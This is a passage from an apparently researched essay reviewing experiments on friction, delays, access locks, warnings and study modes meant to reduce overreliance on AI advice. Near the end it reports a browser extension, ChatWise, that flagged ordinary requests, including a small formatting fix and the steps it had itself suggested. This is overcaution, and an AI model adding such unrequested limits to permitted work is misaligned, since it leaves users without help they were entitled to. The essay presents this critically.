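chance the AI is wrong × chance of catching the error × value of catching it > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check catches 80% of its errors, and catching an error is worth 1 unit of effort. Checking is then worth 0.08 units on average. If working through the explanation takes 0.2 units, and so does doing the task from scratch, checking takes more effort than it is worth, even with the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments were like this. In one, participants guessed the calories in a photo of a meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories in each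 ingredient, which were about as hard to judge as the total. But if the task takes 0.3 units and checking the explanation takes 0.05, the explanation makes checking worthwhile.

In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance. In two further experiments, the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. In a fourth, people overrelied less when they were paid more for right answers. In the fifth, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

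This remedy suits mazes because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one. The three reasons in the foundation manager's letter don make checking much easier, because she still has to read the losing applicant's budget to see whether it is unrealistic. A chatbot that quoted the doubtful line and linked to its page would help her more than one that added a fourth reason. The formula also implies that people have less reason to check a better AI. If the chatbot is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth 0.016, and even the easy explanation is no longer worth the effort of checking.

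*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested the idea that people would think harder if they saw only part of an explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete ones worked better. This fits the idea that explanations help mainly by making errors easier to find.

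### From medical checklists to AI advice

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine, where many diagnostic errors result from bias or from putting the evidence together badly rather than from ignorance. A doctor might go through a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis, or have to explicitly rule out an alternative. The medical evidence is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that a randomised trial by Jenkins found that mental health professionals trained in such strategies made fewer errors in written cases, but that Sherbino found no benefit for medical students. Participants in both trials had to remember to use the strategy they were taught, which they wouldn't need to do if a forcing function were built into the screen.

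Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 online participants photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

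Some participants worked without AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this added a note when the AI's confidence was low. The rest had one of three forcing functions, which made them click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The results for the three were too similar to tell apart, so the table combines them.

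| | No AI | AI advice shown at once | AI advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing cut overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than those who had no AI. Wrong advice had reduced the number of correct answers, and forcing recovered a little under half of that loss. It did not significantly change overall accuracy.

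People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but those differences could be due to chance. The better-known claim that people dislike the designs that help them most is based on a correlation, in which participants who liked and trusted a version more did worse with it when the AI was wrong.

The researchers also split participants at the median score for need for cognition. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helps people who are already inclined to think, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is thin. A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the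 two groups differ, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose by 21 points among those who enjoy effortful thinking and 17 among the others, both significant gains. The difference was clearer for the complete decision, including the replacement, where the gains were 9 points and 3.

The people who enjoy thinking also liked forcing less than ordinary advice, while the others rated the two about the same. In an experiment on loan decisions made with AI, Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people high and low in need for cognition, though it tested styles of explanation rather than forcing functions.

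### Wrong advice caught, right advice rejected

Forcing helped people catch many more errors but didn't raise their overall accuracy, because it also made them reject some good advice. We can estimate that loss from the figures above. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions. People who saw its advice at once averaged 56% overall but only 8% when it was wrong, so they must have scored about 72% when it was right. The same calculation gives about 67% for people with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right.

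If people behaved the same way with a better or worse AI, their overall accuracy would be:

| How often the AI is right | Advice shown at once | With forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 47% |
| 75% (the experiment) | 56% | 57% |
| 90% | 66% | 63% |
| 98% | 71% | 66% |

Forcing people to judge first helps if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time, and does harm above that. The loss of 5 points is only an estimate, and a loss of 2 would raise the threshold to about 90%. People also tend to adjust their trust as they get to know a system. Still, a forcing function that helped with an unreliable AI can do harm as the AI improves, even without counting the extra time it takes.

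Whether forcing is worthwhile also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, forcing would still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation were at least two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good one. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, accepting a bad recommendation would have to be about 13 times as harmful.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only in the few cases where doing so is likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is unsure. That would avoid most of the loss, provided the AI's uncertainty predicts its errors well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also considers adapting the support to the person, based partly on their need for cognition.

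### Questions about an AI's plan

Most of what people ask of chatbots has no right answer, unlike a choice of ingredients. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions on longer work. Their 214 online participants reviewed AI output for five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each task, they saw the AI's plan (a list of proposed steps) and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant ones.

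Before giving feedback on the AI's work, one group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues then counted how often people's written feedback missed the error.

The group that looked for assumptions missed errors least often, and the group that asked "what if" missed them most often. The difference between these two was significant (p = 0.008), but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show whether either question is better than none. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one. None of the exercises made the work feel significantly more demanding, and participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

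In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions reportedly more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with the control group (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But this analysis ranks all four groups in the opposite order from the raw results, and implies that people did better on the tasks with errors, when they had done worse. The simplest explanation is that the researchers coded accurate answers as inaccurate and vice versa. In that case, the analysis would be good evidence that looking for assumptions helps. Until they clarify this, the result isn't usable evidence either way.

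The control group also did more than an ordinary user would. Everyone rated how ready the AI's work was, then rated it again and wrote feedback, with a possible bonus for good feedback. These tasks are themselves forcing functions, so the extra questions may have had little to add.

### Friction in every exchange

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built obstacles into every exchange with a chatbot. Each of their 24 participants wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with altered versions of it. After each answer, they rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

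| How people wrote | Sense of ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Alone | 4.7 |
| Chatbot replies only with questions | 4.3 |
| Prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is half as long | 3.9 |
| Chatbot replies with one sentence at a time | 3.4 |
| Reply disappears after 15 seconds, until the user reveals it again | 3.2 |
| User drafts an answer before the chatbot replies | 3.0 |
| Reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 3.0 |
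| Ordinary chatbot | 2.0 |

All six obstacles increased people's sense of ownership, but also their workload and the time they spent. An answer took 3.2 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot and about 6.6 minutes with the 20-word minimum. Writing alone was faster than using any of the altered versions, and it gave people the strongest sense of ownership and the best memory of what they had written (0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot). These texts were short, and the results might differ for longer tasks that need information from the AI.

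The obstacles also directed people's effort to different things. The chatbot that asked questions raised the memory score by 0.40, and one participant said it gave directions on what to think about. Holding down four keys mostly drew people's attention to the keys. With the 20-word minimum, one participant padded prompts with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A word minimum is easy to enforce, but it checks only length, so people who just want the answer will meet it in the easiest way they can.

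Of the obstacles tested, having to draft an answer first was the closest to the usual advice to think before asking. It slightly increased people's sense of ownership and was the only obstacle that did not improve average recall. In interviews, however, people named it second most often as the obstacle that had made the writing feel most like theirs. The experiment did not test whether any of the obstacles helped people catch wrong answers, and people can feel that a text is their own even when it contains a false claim.

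### Warnings and biased advice

Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a forcing function with a warning. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. For example, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence, although the first had worse ratings and cost more. When a separate AI detected this kind of manipulation, some participants saw a cartoon dog beside the chat bark and show a short message they could dismiss. Others had to write a reply to the dog before they could continue.

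People went along with 71.7% of the chatbot's attempts to steer them without the dog and 53.7% with the plain warning, a significant reduction. When the warning came with a compulsory reply, they went along with 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. The researchers had predicted that this version would work best. A briefing on manipulative tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a writing exercise.

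With only 30 people in each group, the hotel experiment can't show that the reply made the warning less effective. It does give designers a reason to try a well-timed warning before adding more work for users. In experiments on classifying tissue samples, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) also found that a warning reduced people's tendency to adopt an AI's mistakes. But the hotel choice had no real consequences, and people who see such warnings every day may learn to ignore them.

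Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of an AI's bias in an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, published in Scientific Reports in 2026 and described by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. The 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with advice from the biased AI. The forcing functions failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

The type of error may explain this. A person who looks harder at a maze or a photo of a meal can see that the AI is wrong. But bias is a pattern across many cases, so a recommendation to treat one patient as dangerous may seem reasonable however long someone thinks about it. The problem becomes visible only when similar patients from another group get different recommendations, and people who are forced to examine each case separately have little chance of noticing this.

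Changing the form of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on a similar problem, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022). In it, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI flagged a feature of the case without making a recommendation, their decisions remained unbiased. This approach adds no extra step. The foundation's chatbot could point out that one budget has no reserve for delays and let the manager decide how much that matters.

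### Finding out whether the AI was right

All these designs ask people to judge an AI's answer, but people can learn to do this well only if they sometimes find out whether the answer was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted in December 2025) re-examined 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which had found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice.

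The table compares the performance of people using AI with that of either people or AI alone, whichever did better. Differences are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals, and negative values mean that people using AI did worse.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

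Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse teamwork. With feedback, the estimated association is positive, but it is based on 24 results and the true value could be zero. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust. For example, someone who sees that confident explanations for one kind of case keep turning out wrong can start to discount them.

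None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback, so the comparison is only a correlation. Researchers may, for example, have given feedback in tasks that were easier to learn. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues controlled for the other study characteristics Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time. Shaw and Nave did assign feedback at random, and participants who received it overrode the faulty chatbot about twice as often, but they were also paid for right answers.

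Feedback works best when it is quick and accurate. Programmers can get such feedback by running their code, but the manager may wait two years to learn how a grant turned out, and she will never learn what a rejected applicant would have done with the money. Her foundation could shorten the wait by giving her old applications with known results, so she could compare her own predictions and the chatbot's with what happened. But she would still be practising only on applicants who had received funding.

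## Delaying or rationing access to the AI

Delaying access to a chatbot can give people time to attempt a task themselves, but it can't by itself make them do so. If the chatbot stays locked for ten minutes, the foundation manager has time to read both applications and form a view, but she may spend it on her email instead. In the Berlin trial, students who had to wait ten minutes for the AI tutor had no advantage over those who had it from the start.

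Wu and colleagues rationed help by charging for each request. Other researchers have slowed the AI's replies, allowed access only at certain stages of a task, or withheld access until the user had done some work.

### Waiting for the reply

The shortest delays last seconds. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot begin each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Each of their 240 participants completed three tasks, all with the same delay. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school website, and the others did advice tasks, such as replying to a friend who wanted to leave marketing and become an artist.

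The delay made no detectable difference to how people used the chatbot. With a 20-second wait, they sent about as many prompts and copied about as often as with a 2-second wait, and they didn't find the work significantly more demanding.

The delay changed how people rated the answers, although the same model wrote all of them. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 against 6.19). Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Only five said they had used the time, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

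A short pause may therefore improve people's opinion of the chatbot without making them think harder. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly. The experiment didn't test whether people caught wrong answers, so it can't show whether a slower reply leads to less checking. Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial pause can mislead people about how much work went into an answer. Designers could avoid this by telling users why the chatbot is waiting.

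### Help at the start or at the end

Longer delays raise the question of when in a task people should get help. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine they were city councillors. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants wrote an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer, based on seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs and a campaign group's pamphlet.

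The researchers randomly gave people 10 or 30 minutes. They also varied when people could use a chatbot that had access to the documents: during the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy a source was. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

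| | AI in first third | AI throughout | AI in final third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| Essay score, 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Documents recalled out of 7, 30 minutes | 2.23 | 2.03 | 2.56 | 2.99 |
| Gap between arguments for and against, 30 minutes | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 4.41 |

The effect of when people got access to the AI clearly depended on how much time they had (p < 0.001), but the evidence from comparing individual groups is weaker. With 10 minutes, both groups that started with AI did better than the group that got it late, but not significantly better than the group that never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly, so the abstract's claim that early access "impaired" performance is too strong.

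Combining the groups makes the trend look more reliable. Among people given 30 minutes, those who started without AI scored about 1.2 points higher than those who started with it, a difference nearly three times its standard error. But Zhi and colleagues don't report this comparison, and choosing groupings after seeing the results tends to exaggerate effects.

Whether people work alone before or after getting help may matter as much as how long they spend on each. In the 30-minute version, the early group had AI for the first 10 minutes and then worked alone for 20, while the late group worked alone for 20 minutes and then had AI for 10. The early group seems to have got little from its time alone. Compared with the 10-minute version, its essays contained only 0.28 more arguments that the chatbot hadn't already supplied, whereas the late group's contained 1.80 more. People who started with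 AI commonly used it to summarise the documents or clarify a point, and most did not ask it to make the decision. Even these uses may have narrowed what they went on to consider.

Among people given 30 minutes, those who had AI throughout also remembered significantly fewer documents than those without it. People given 10 minutes remembered about two documents, with or without AI.

Working alone also had a drawback, because it produced the most one-sided essays. People who got AI at the end made about as many arguments as people without it, but balanced them better. One participant wrote an essay, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the company's $19 million and added the financial advantages of doing so. A more balanced essay doesn't necessarily reach a better decision, since the evidence may favour one side. But an objection the manager hadn't considered could be useful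 to her even after she has chosen a grantee.

Late access to the AI was of little use to people who were short of time. In the 10-minute version, access came with just over three minutes left, and 38% of the group made little or no use of it. If the manager's board meets in 15 minutes, locking her chatbot could leave her with neither a careful judgement of her own nor time to use the AI's.

Thinking first can also help people come up with ideas. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked people for arguments supporting health claims, and introduced a language model either before or after they had thought of their own. Those who started alone had more original ideas and more confidence in their creativity. The researchers had told everyone not to worry about whether the ideas were true, so the result is little evidence about judgement. Zhi and colleagues report that, in a mathematics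 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, AI explanations helped students most when they had attempted the problem first.

### Starting the work to unlock the AI

A timer unlocks the AI even if the user has done nothing. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) instead tested a lock that opens once the user has made a start, in an experiment with 398 participants. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and the chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

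Participants wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources in favour and two against. They then judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, this time without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot that would write text on request. The other two groups started with a "Teach-me" mode, which offered guidance but wouldn't write the essay, and could later unlock a "Tell-me" mode that would. For the engagement group, Tell-me became available once the draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. A language model checked the draft, and a ring on the screen showed how close the writer was. Each person in the matched-time group was matched to a member of the engagement group, and Tell-me was due to open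 after the same number of minutes as it had for that member, whatever the draft contained.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by engagement | Unlocked after matched time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
| Prompts per person | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching the AI's text word for word | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
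| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages caught, with the error correctly classified | – | 38% | 44% | 45% |

The engagement group spent longer writing, used less of the AI's text and judged the passages faster than people who had the ordinary chatbot. The total time was almost identical. The engagement group reported more effort (5.15 out of 7, against 4.47) but not significantly more frustration, and didn't feel significantly more ownership of their essays.

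However, the engagement group wasn't significantly better at telling sound passages from flawed ones. It correctly classified 90% of the flaws it spotted, compared with 78% for the ordinary chatbot group. But when all flawed passages are counted, as in the table, the difference could be due to chance. Su and colleagues also report that the engagement group was more accurate per minute, which mostly reflects its speed.

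The matched-time group gives the clearest evidence that a delay doesn't guarantee any work. Tell-me opened for 60 members of this group before they finished. By then, only 22 of them had written the position and supporting argument that the engagement lock would have required, and 16 had written nothing. Some may have been reading or thinking instead.

Even so, requiring engagement had little effect beyond that of the wait itself. The engagement group sent more prompts than the matched-time group and spent about three minutes less judging the passages. The two groups spent a similar amount of time writing, used similar amounts of AI text, reported similar effort, and caught and classified errors equally well.

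The comparison is also flawed. Su and colleagues recruited the matched-time group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Tell-me never opened for 34 of the group's 94 members, in 14 cases because of a fault in the timer. The other 20 either finished before the scheduled time or were matched to someone who had never unlocked it. Any of these problems could explain small differences between the two groups.

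Su and colleagues suggest that the engagement group judged passages faster because it had already done more of the thinking. If that were the whole explanation, people who wrote without AI should have been fast too, but they took 21 minutes. The guidance may have mattered more than the lock. The engagement group sent about four fifths of its prompts in Teach-me mode, and fewer than half of those who unlocked Tell-me ever used it. Giving another group both modes from the start would help show whether the lock made any difference.

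The unlocking rule may also have affected what people wrote. It required a position and a reason but not an objection, and the engagement group's essays contained fewer counterarguments than those written with the ordinary chatbot. The foundation manager could satisfy a rule like this by glancing at the two budgets and typing that she prefers the second applicant because it is cheaper, but she would then have an opinion to defend that she had barely thought about.

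### Software that learns when to open the AI

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) let software choose when students could use the AI. The software used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The 105 university students in the study read three texts about social media and self-image and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. They had to answer each question correctly before moving on.

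The program had data on the student's wrong answers on the current question and text, the time spent on that text, and the earlier texts on which the student had used AI. At each step it either kept the chatbot locked or opened it for the rest of the text. In outline, its reward was

finishing the task − time taken + alternating between using and not using AI + access after a struggle − access too early

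The formula doesn't measure what students remember later. It is based on the researchers' theories about learning, including "productive failure", the idea that people learn more from an explanation if they have first tried and failed. It therefore rewarded the program for opening the AI after a struggle. The program practised on simulated students, which the researchers modelled on a pilot with nine people, so it didn't learn from real students that this was the best time.

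After the reading, students did a group drawing activity to take their minds off the texts, then answered a final set of questions without AI.

| | AI always available | Program decides | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36 | 37 | 32 |
| Final test score, out of 8 | 4.03 | 5.11 | 5.25 |
| Answers correctly judged right or wrong by the student, out of 8 | 5.17 | 5.95 | 5.84 |
| AI requests per student | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0 |

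Students with timed access scored higher on the test than those with unrestricted access (p = 0.014) and judged their own answers more accurately. But they scored no better than students without AI (p = 0.76), much as the tutor in the Turkish classes was no better than a textbook. This is less surprising given that 43% of the timed group never used the AI, either because the program kept it locked or because they chose not to. During the reading, the timed group made fewer mistakes than students without AI, but this difference was no longer significant after controlling for gender.

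The advantage over unrestricted access is also less certain than the p-value alone would imply. Rotter and colleagues ran nine sessions and gave everyone in a session the same kind of access, so each condition had only a few sessions. The analysis treated the students as independent, although fatigue or a noisy room could have affected everyone in a session. The experimenter also strongly encouraged students to use the AI whenever they could, which may have made unrestricted access look worse than it would if students decided for themselves. The experiment didn't compare the learning program with a simple rule, such as allowing access to the chatbot after two wrong answers, so we can't tell whether the program was needed.

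Students can learn to exploit this kind of rule. One student wrote that they were tempted to answer wrongly on purpose to get access to the AI, especially when they didn't want to think. Answering wrongly takes one click, so it is an even easier way to fake effort than padding prompts, as in Chen and Gero's experiment.

### Too little friction and too much

If some delay helps and a very long one drives people away, there should be a best amount in between. This is often described as an inverted U, in which people skim when there is too little friction and give up when there is too much. Tan and colleagues present one version of this idea, that too much friction becomes an unnecessary burden, as an established result. They cite Stackpole's article *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, which is about an experiment by researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture.

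*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment that used highlighting rather than delays. In it, 140 Accenture research staff used ChatGPT's output to prepare two company summaries within 70 hours. The "medium friction" version highlighted possible errors and omissions in colour. The "full friction" version also highlighted text that appeared to be correct, and a third group saw no highlighting. Chakraborty, an Accenture executive, writes that full highlighting improved the detection of errors and omissions but made the work take longer, while the medium version seemed to strike the best balance.

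Neither account reports that accuracy fell when friction became too high, as an inverted U for accuracy would require. The medium version was "best" only because it took less time, and whether that makes it preferable depends on how much an hour of work is worth compared with an undetected error. The highlighting slowed people down, but it also made checking easier by showing them where to look. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* claims only that some friction can raise accuracy without significantly lengthening the work. Gosline, the MIT researcher who worked with Accenture, nevertheless speaks of a "Goldilocks zone" in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*.

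The inverted U is still plausible, because it can arise even if friction always improves the work of those who put up with it. Suppose 100 people receive a faulty answer, with these invented results:

| Wait | People who stay | Share of them who catch the error | People who catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 minute | 90 | 70% | 63 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 80% | 40 |

The one-minute wait is best overall, but the longest wait would look best in an experiment that counted only the people who stayed. Researchers therefore have to count those who leave, but most experiments on friction pay people to finish.

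The other experiments on timing don't settle the matter. Tan and colleagues found the highest usefulness ratings at 9 seconds, but the ratings at 20 seconds weren't significantly lower, and ratings don't measure how well people worked. Zhi and colleagues' results suggest that no single delay would suit everyone. Being locked out of the AI for nearly 7 of 10 minutes went badly, while being locked out for 20 of 30 minutes did no apparent harm. The best delay, if there is one, probably depends on the deadline.

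A proper test would vary one kind of friction over several levels, from none to a great deal, and offer people a realistic way to give up. Su and colleagues blocked copying and pasting between their website and other windows to discourage people from using another chatbot. But the manager can open a different chatbot if hers stays locked for too long.

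## AI that teaches, questions or disagrees

Designers can have the AI reply with a hint, a question or an objection instead of a finished solution. The user gets this reply at once but still has to do some of the thinking, whereas locks and delays hold back an answer without changing it.

### Study modes

In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that leads students towards an answer with questions. Learning mode in Anthropic's Claude and Guided Learning in Google's Gemini work similarly.

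An economics student might ask how a tax of $2 per unit will change a market in which buyers want 20 − P units at price P and sellers offer P units. An ordinary chatbot would reply, "Buyers will pay $11, sellers will keep $9, and sales will fall from 10 units to 9." In study mode, the reply might be, "What is the price before the tax? And if buyers pay P after it, how much does the seller keep?" The student works out $10 and P − 2. The chatbot confirms these answers and asks what price would make the two sides match, leaving the student to solve 20 − P = P − 2. A student who had assumed that the tax would raise the price to $12 would now find that buyers want 8 units at that price while sellers offer 10. The ordinary reply gives the right figures without exposing this mistake.

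OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mix of Socratic questions, hints, quizzes and prompts to reflect, adapted to the student's level. At launch, study mode ran on the ordinary model, using written instructions that OpenAI had developed with teachers and learning researchers. The company could revise these instructions quickly, but accepted that the chatbot would sometimes behave inconsistently. The tutor in the Turkish experiment also had teachers' solutions and lists of likely mistakes for each exercise, which a general study mode can't have for every problem a student pastes in.

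### Trials of AI tutors

OpenAI tested study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some could use one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes, while a control group used resources such as Google Search and YouTube, with AI summaries switched off. According to OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026), students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, although technical problems affected how long some students studied.

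The 15% gain is relative, so if the control group averaged 60 points, the study mode group would average 69, not 75. OpenAI was testing its own product and had not finished the analysis. More importantly, no group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether withholding answers helped. Students may have benefited simply from having an AI explain the material. Contractor and Reyes gave students ordinary ChatGPT, and those students also did somewhat better on later tests and essays completed without it. The Sierra Leone trial of Google's Guided Learning also compared it with having no AI. The Turkish experiment did include a plain chatbot, and it remains the clearest evidence that hints can prevent the harm that finished answers cause.

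OpenAI concluded from its trial that exam scores are too narrow a measure, and is developing its own set of measures that also covers outcomes such as persistence and motivation. *OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a comment on a Durham University website, is suspicious of a company that has to invent a new measure to show that its product works. That is reasonable, but the set also includes established tests from other developers. OpenAI is testing the measures with the University of Tartu and Stanford on nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. If the researchers also report ordinary exam scores, readers can see whether the two kinds of measure agree.

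Some AI tutors have outperformed stronger alternatives than a search engine. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Kestin and colleagues found that college students learned more physics from a purpose-built AI tutor than from an active-learning class. Contractor and Reyes caution that results from customised systems like this one are less informative about the chatbots students actually use.

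A tutor can also leave students worse off. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the University of Maryland trial, in which researchers randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the tutor to their courses in autumn 2025. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all courses, they were 0.29 lower, a difference that was only borderline significant. The estimated loss was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to college.

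Each instructor chose whether the AI would tutor students or instruct them directly, so the study did not test hints alone. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were about practice or preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Students with access visited the course website on fewer days and took part less in its discussions, quizzes and assignments, and those who used the tutor more often reported asking their instructors fewer questions. The tutor may therefore have replaced activities that would have taught them more. But there were only 30 instructors, so differences in how they taught or graded could also have affected the result.

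### Getting students to stay

According to OpenAI, students can turn study mode on in a new or existing chat and turn it off in the middle of a conversation. If the economics student gets tired of questions, they can turn it off with one click and get the answer, $11, by sending one more message.

Public figures on how many students keep these modes on are hard to find, but older learning software gives some idea of the problem. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use learning software as directed. This matters because

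average gain = share of students who use the tutor × gain among those who use it

If a tutor raises its users' scores by 10 points, the average across all students offered it rises by half a point when 5% of them use it and by 5 points when half do. OpenAI's trial likewise measured the average effect of being offered study mode, and students differed in how much they used it.

Barshay reports more encouraging figures for Goblins, a mathematics website with an AI tutor that a school district in Arizona introduced to 6,000 pupils. Half of them solved at least two problems a week. These pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, though they may have been more motivated. Only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week, the more usual standard for sufficient use. Barshay suggests that having teachers choose which problems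 to assign may have helped. Pupils can't leave an assignment as easily as they can leave an optional mode.

But an easy way to skip the questions is also useful, because someone who understands the tax problem and only wants to check the arithmetic gains nothing from being asked more.

### A second AI that comments on the first

ChatWise, a browser extension, is designed to help students decide what to request from ChatGPT, whereas a study mode changes how a chatbot responds. It classifies each prompt a student sends and shows its own feedback, without altering ChatGPT's reply. When one student asked ChatGPT for some options, ChatWise displayed a question about what the student had already considered and hoped to achieve.

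In *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 18 graduate students try ChatWise and then suggest improvements. Each student reviewed a research paper or solved two short programming problems, first with ChatGPT alone and then with ChatWise as well. One student said ChatWise helped them "snap out of autopilot mode".

Other users disagreed with ChatWise's assessments of what they should delegate. One had finished a program and wanted ChatGPT to fix a small formatting error, but got a red warning about direct assistance. Another followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into smaller steps, but it then flagged the requests for those steps.

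Fan and colleagues call this a paradox, because a system meant to protect people's control over their thinking can take some of that control away. They distinguish task agency (deciding how the work proceeds), cognitive agency (deciding which thinking to do oneself) and interaction agency (deciding when and how an AI takes part). If software made the foundation manager explain her reasoning before every request, it might strengthen her cognitive agency but would weaken the other two. The students wanted feedback that reflected their experience and the earlier conversation. They also wanted to be able to dismiss it, correct it or return to it later.

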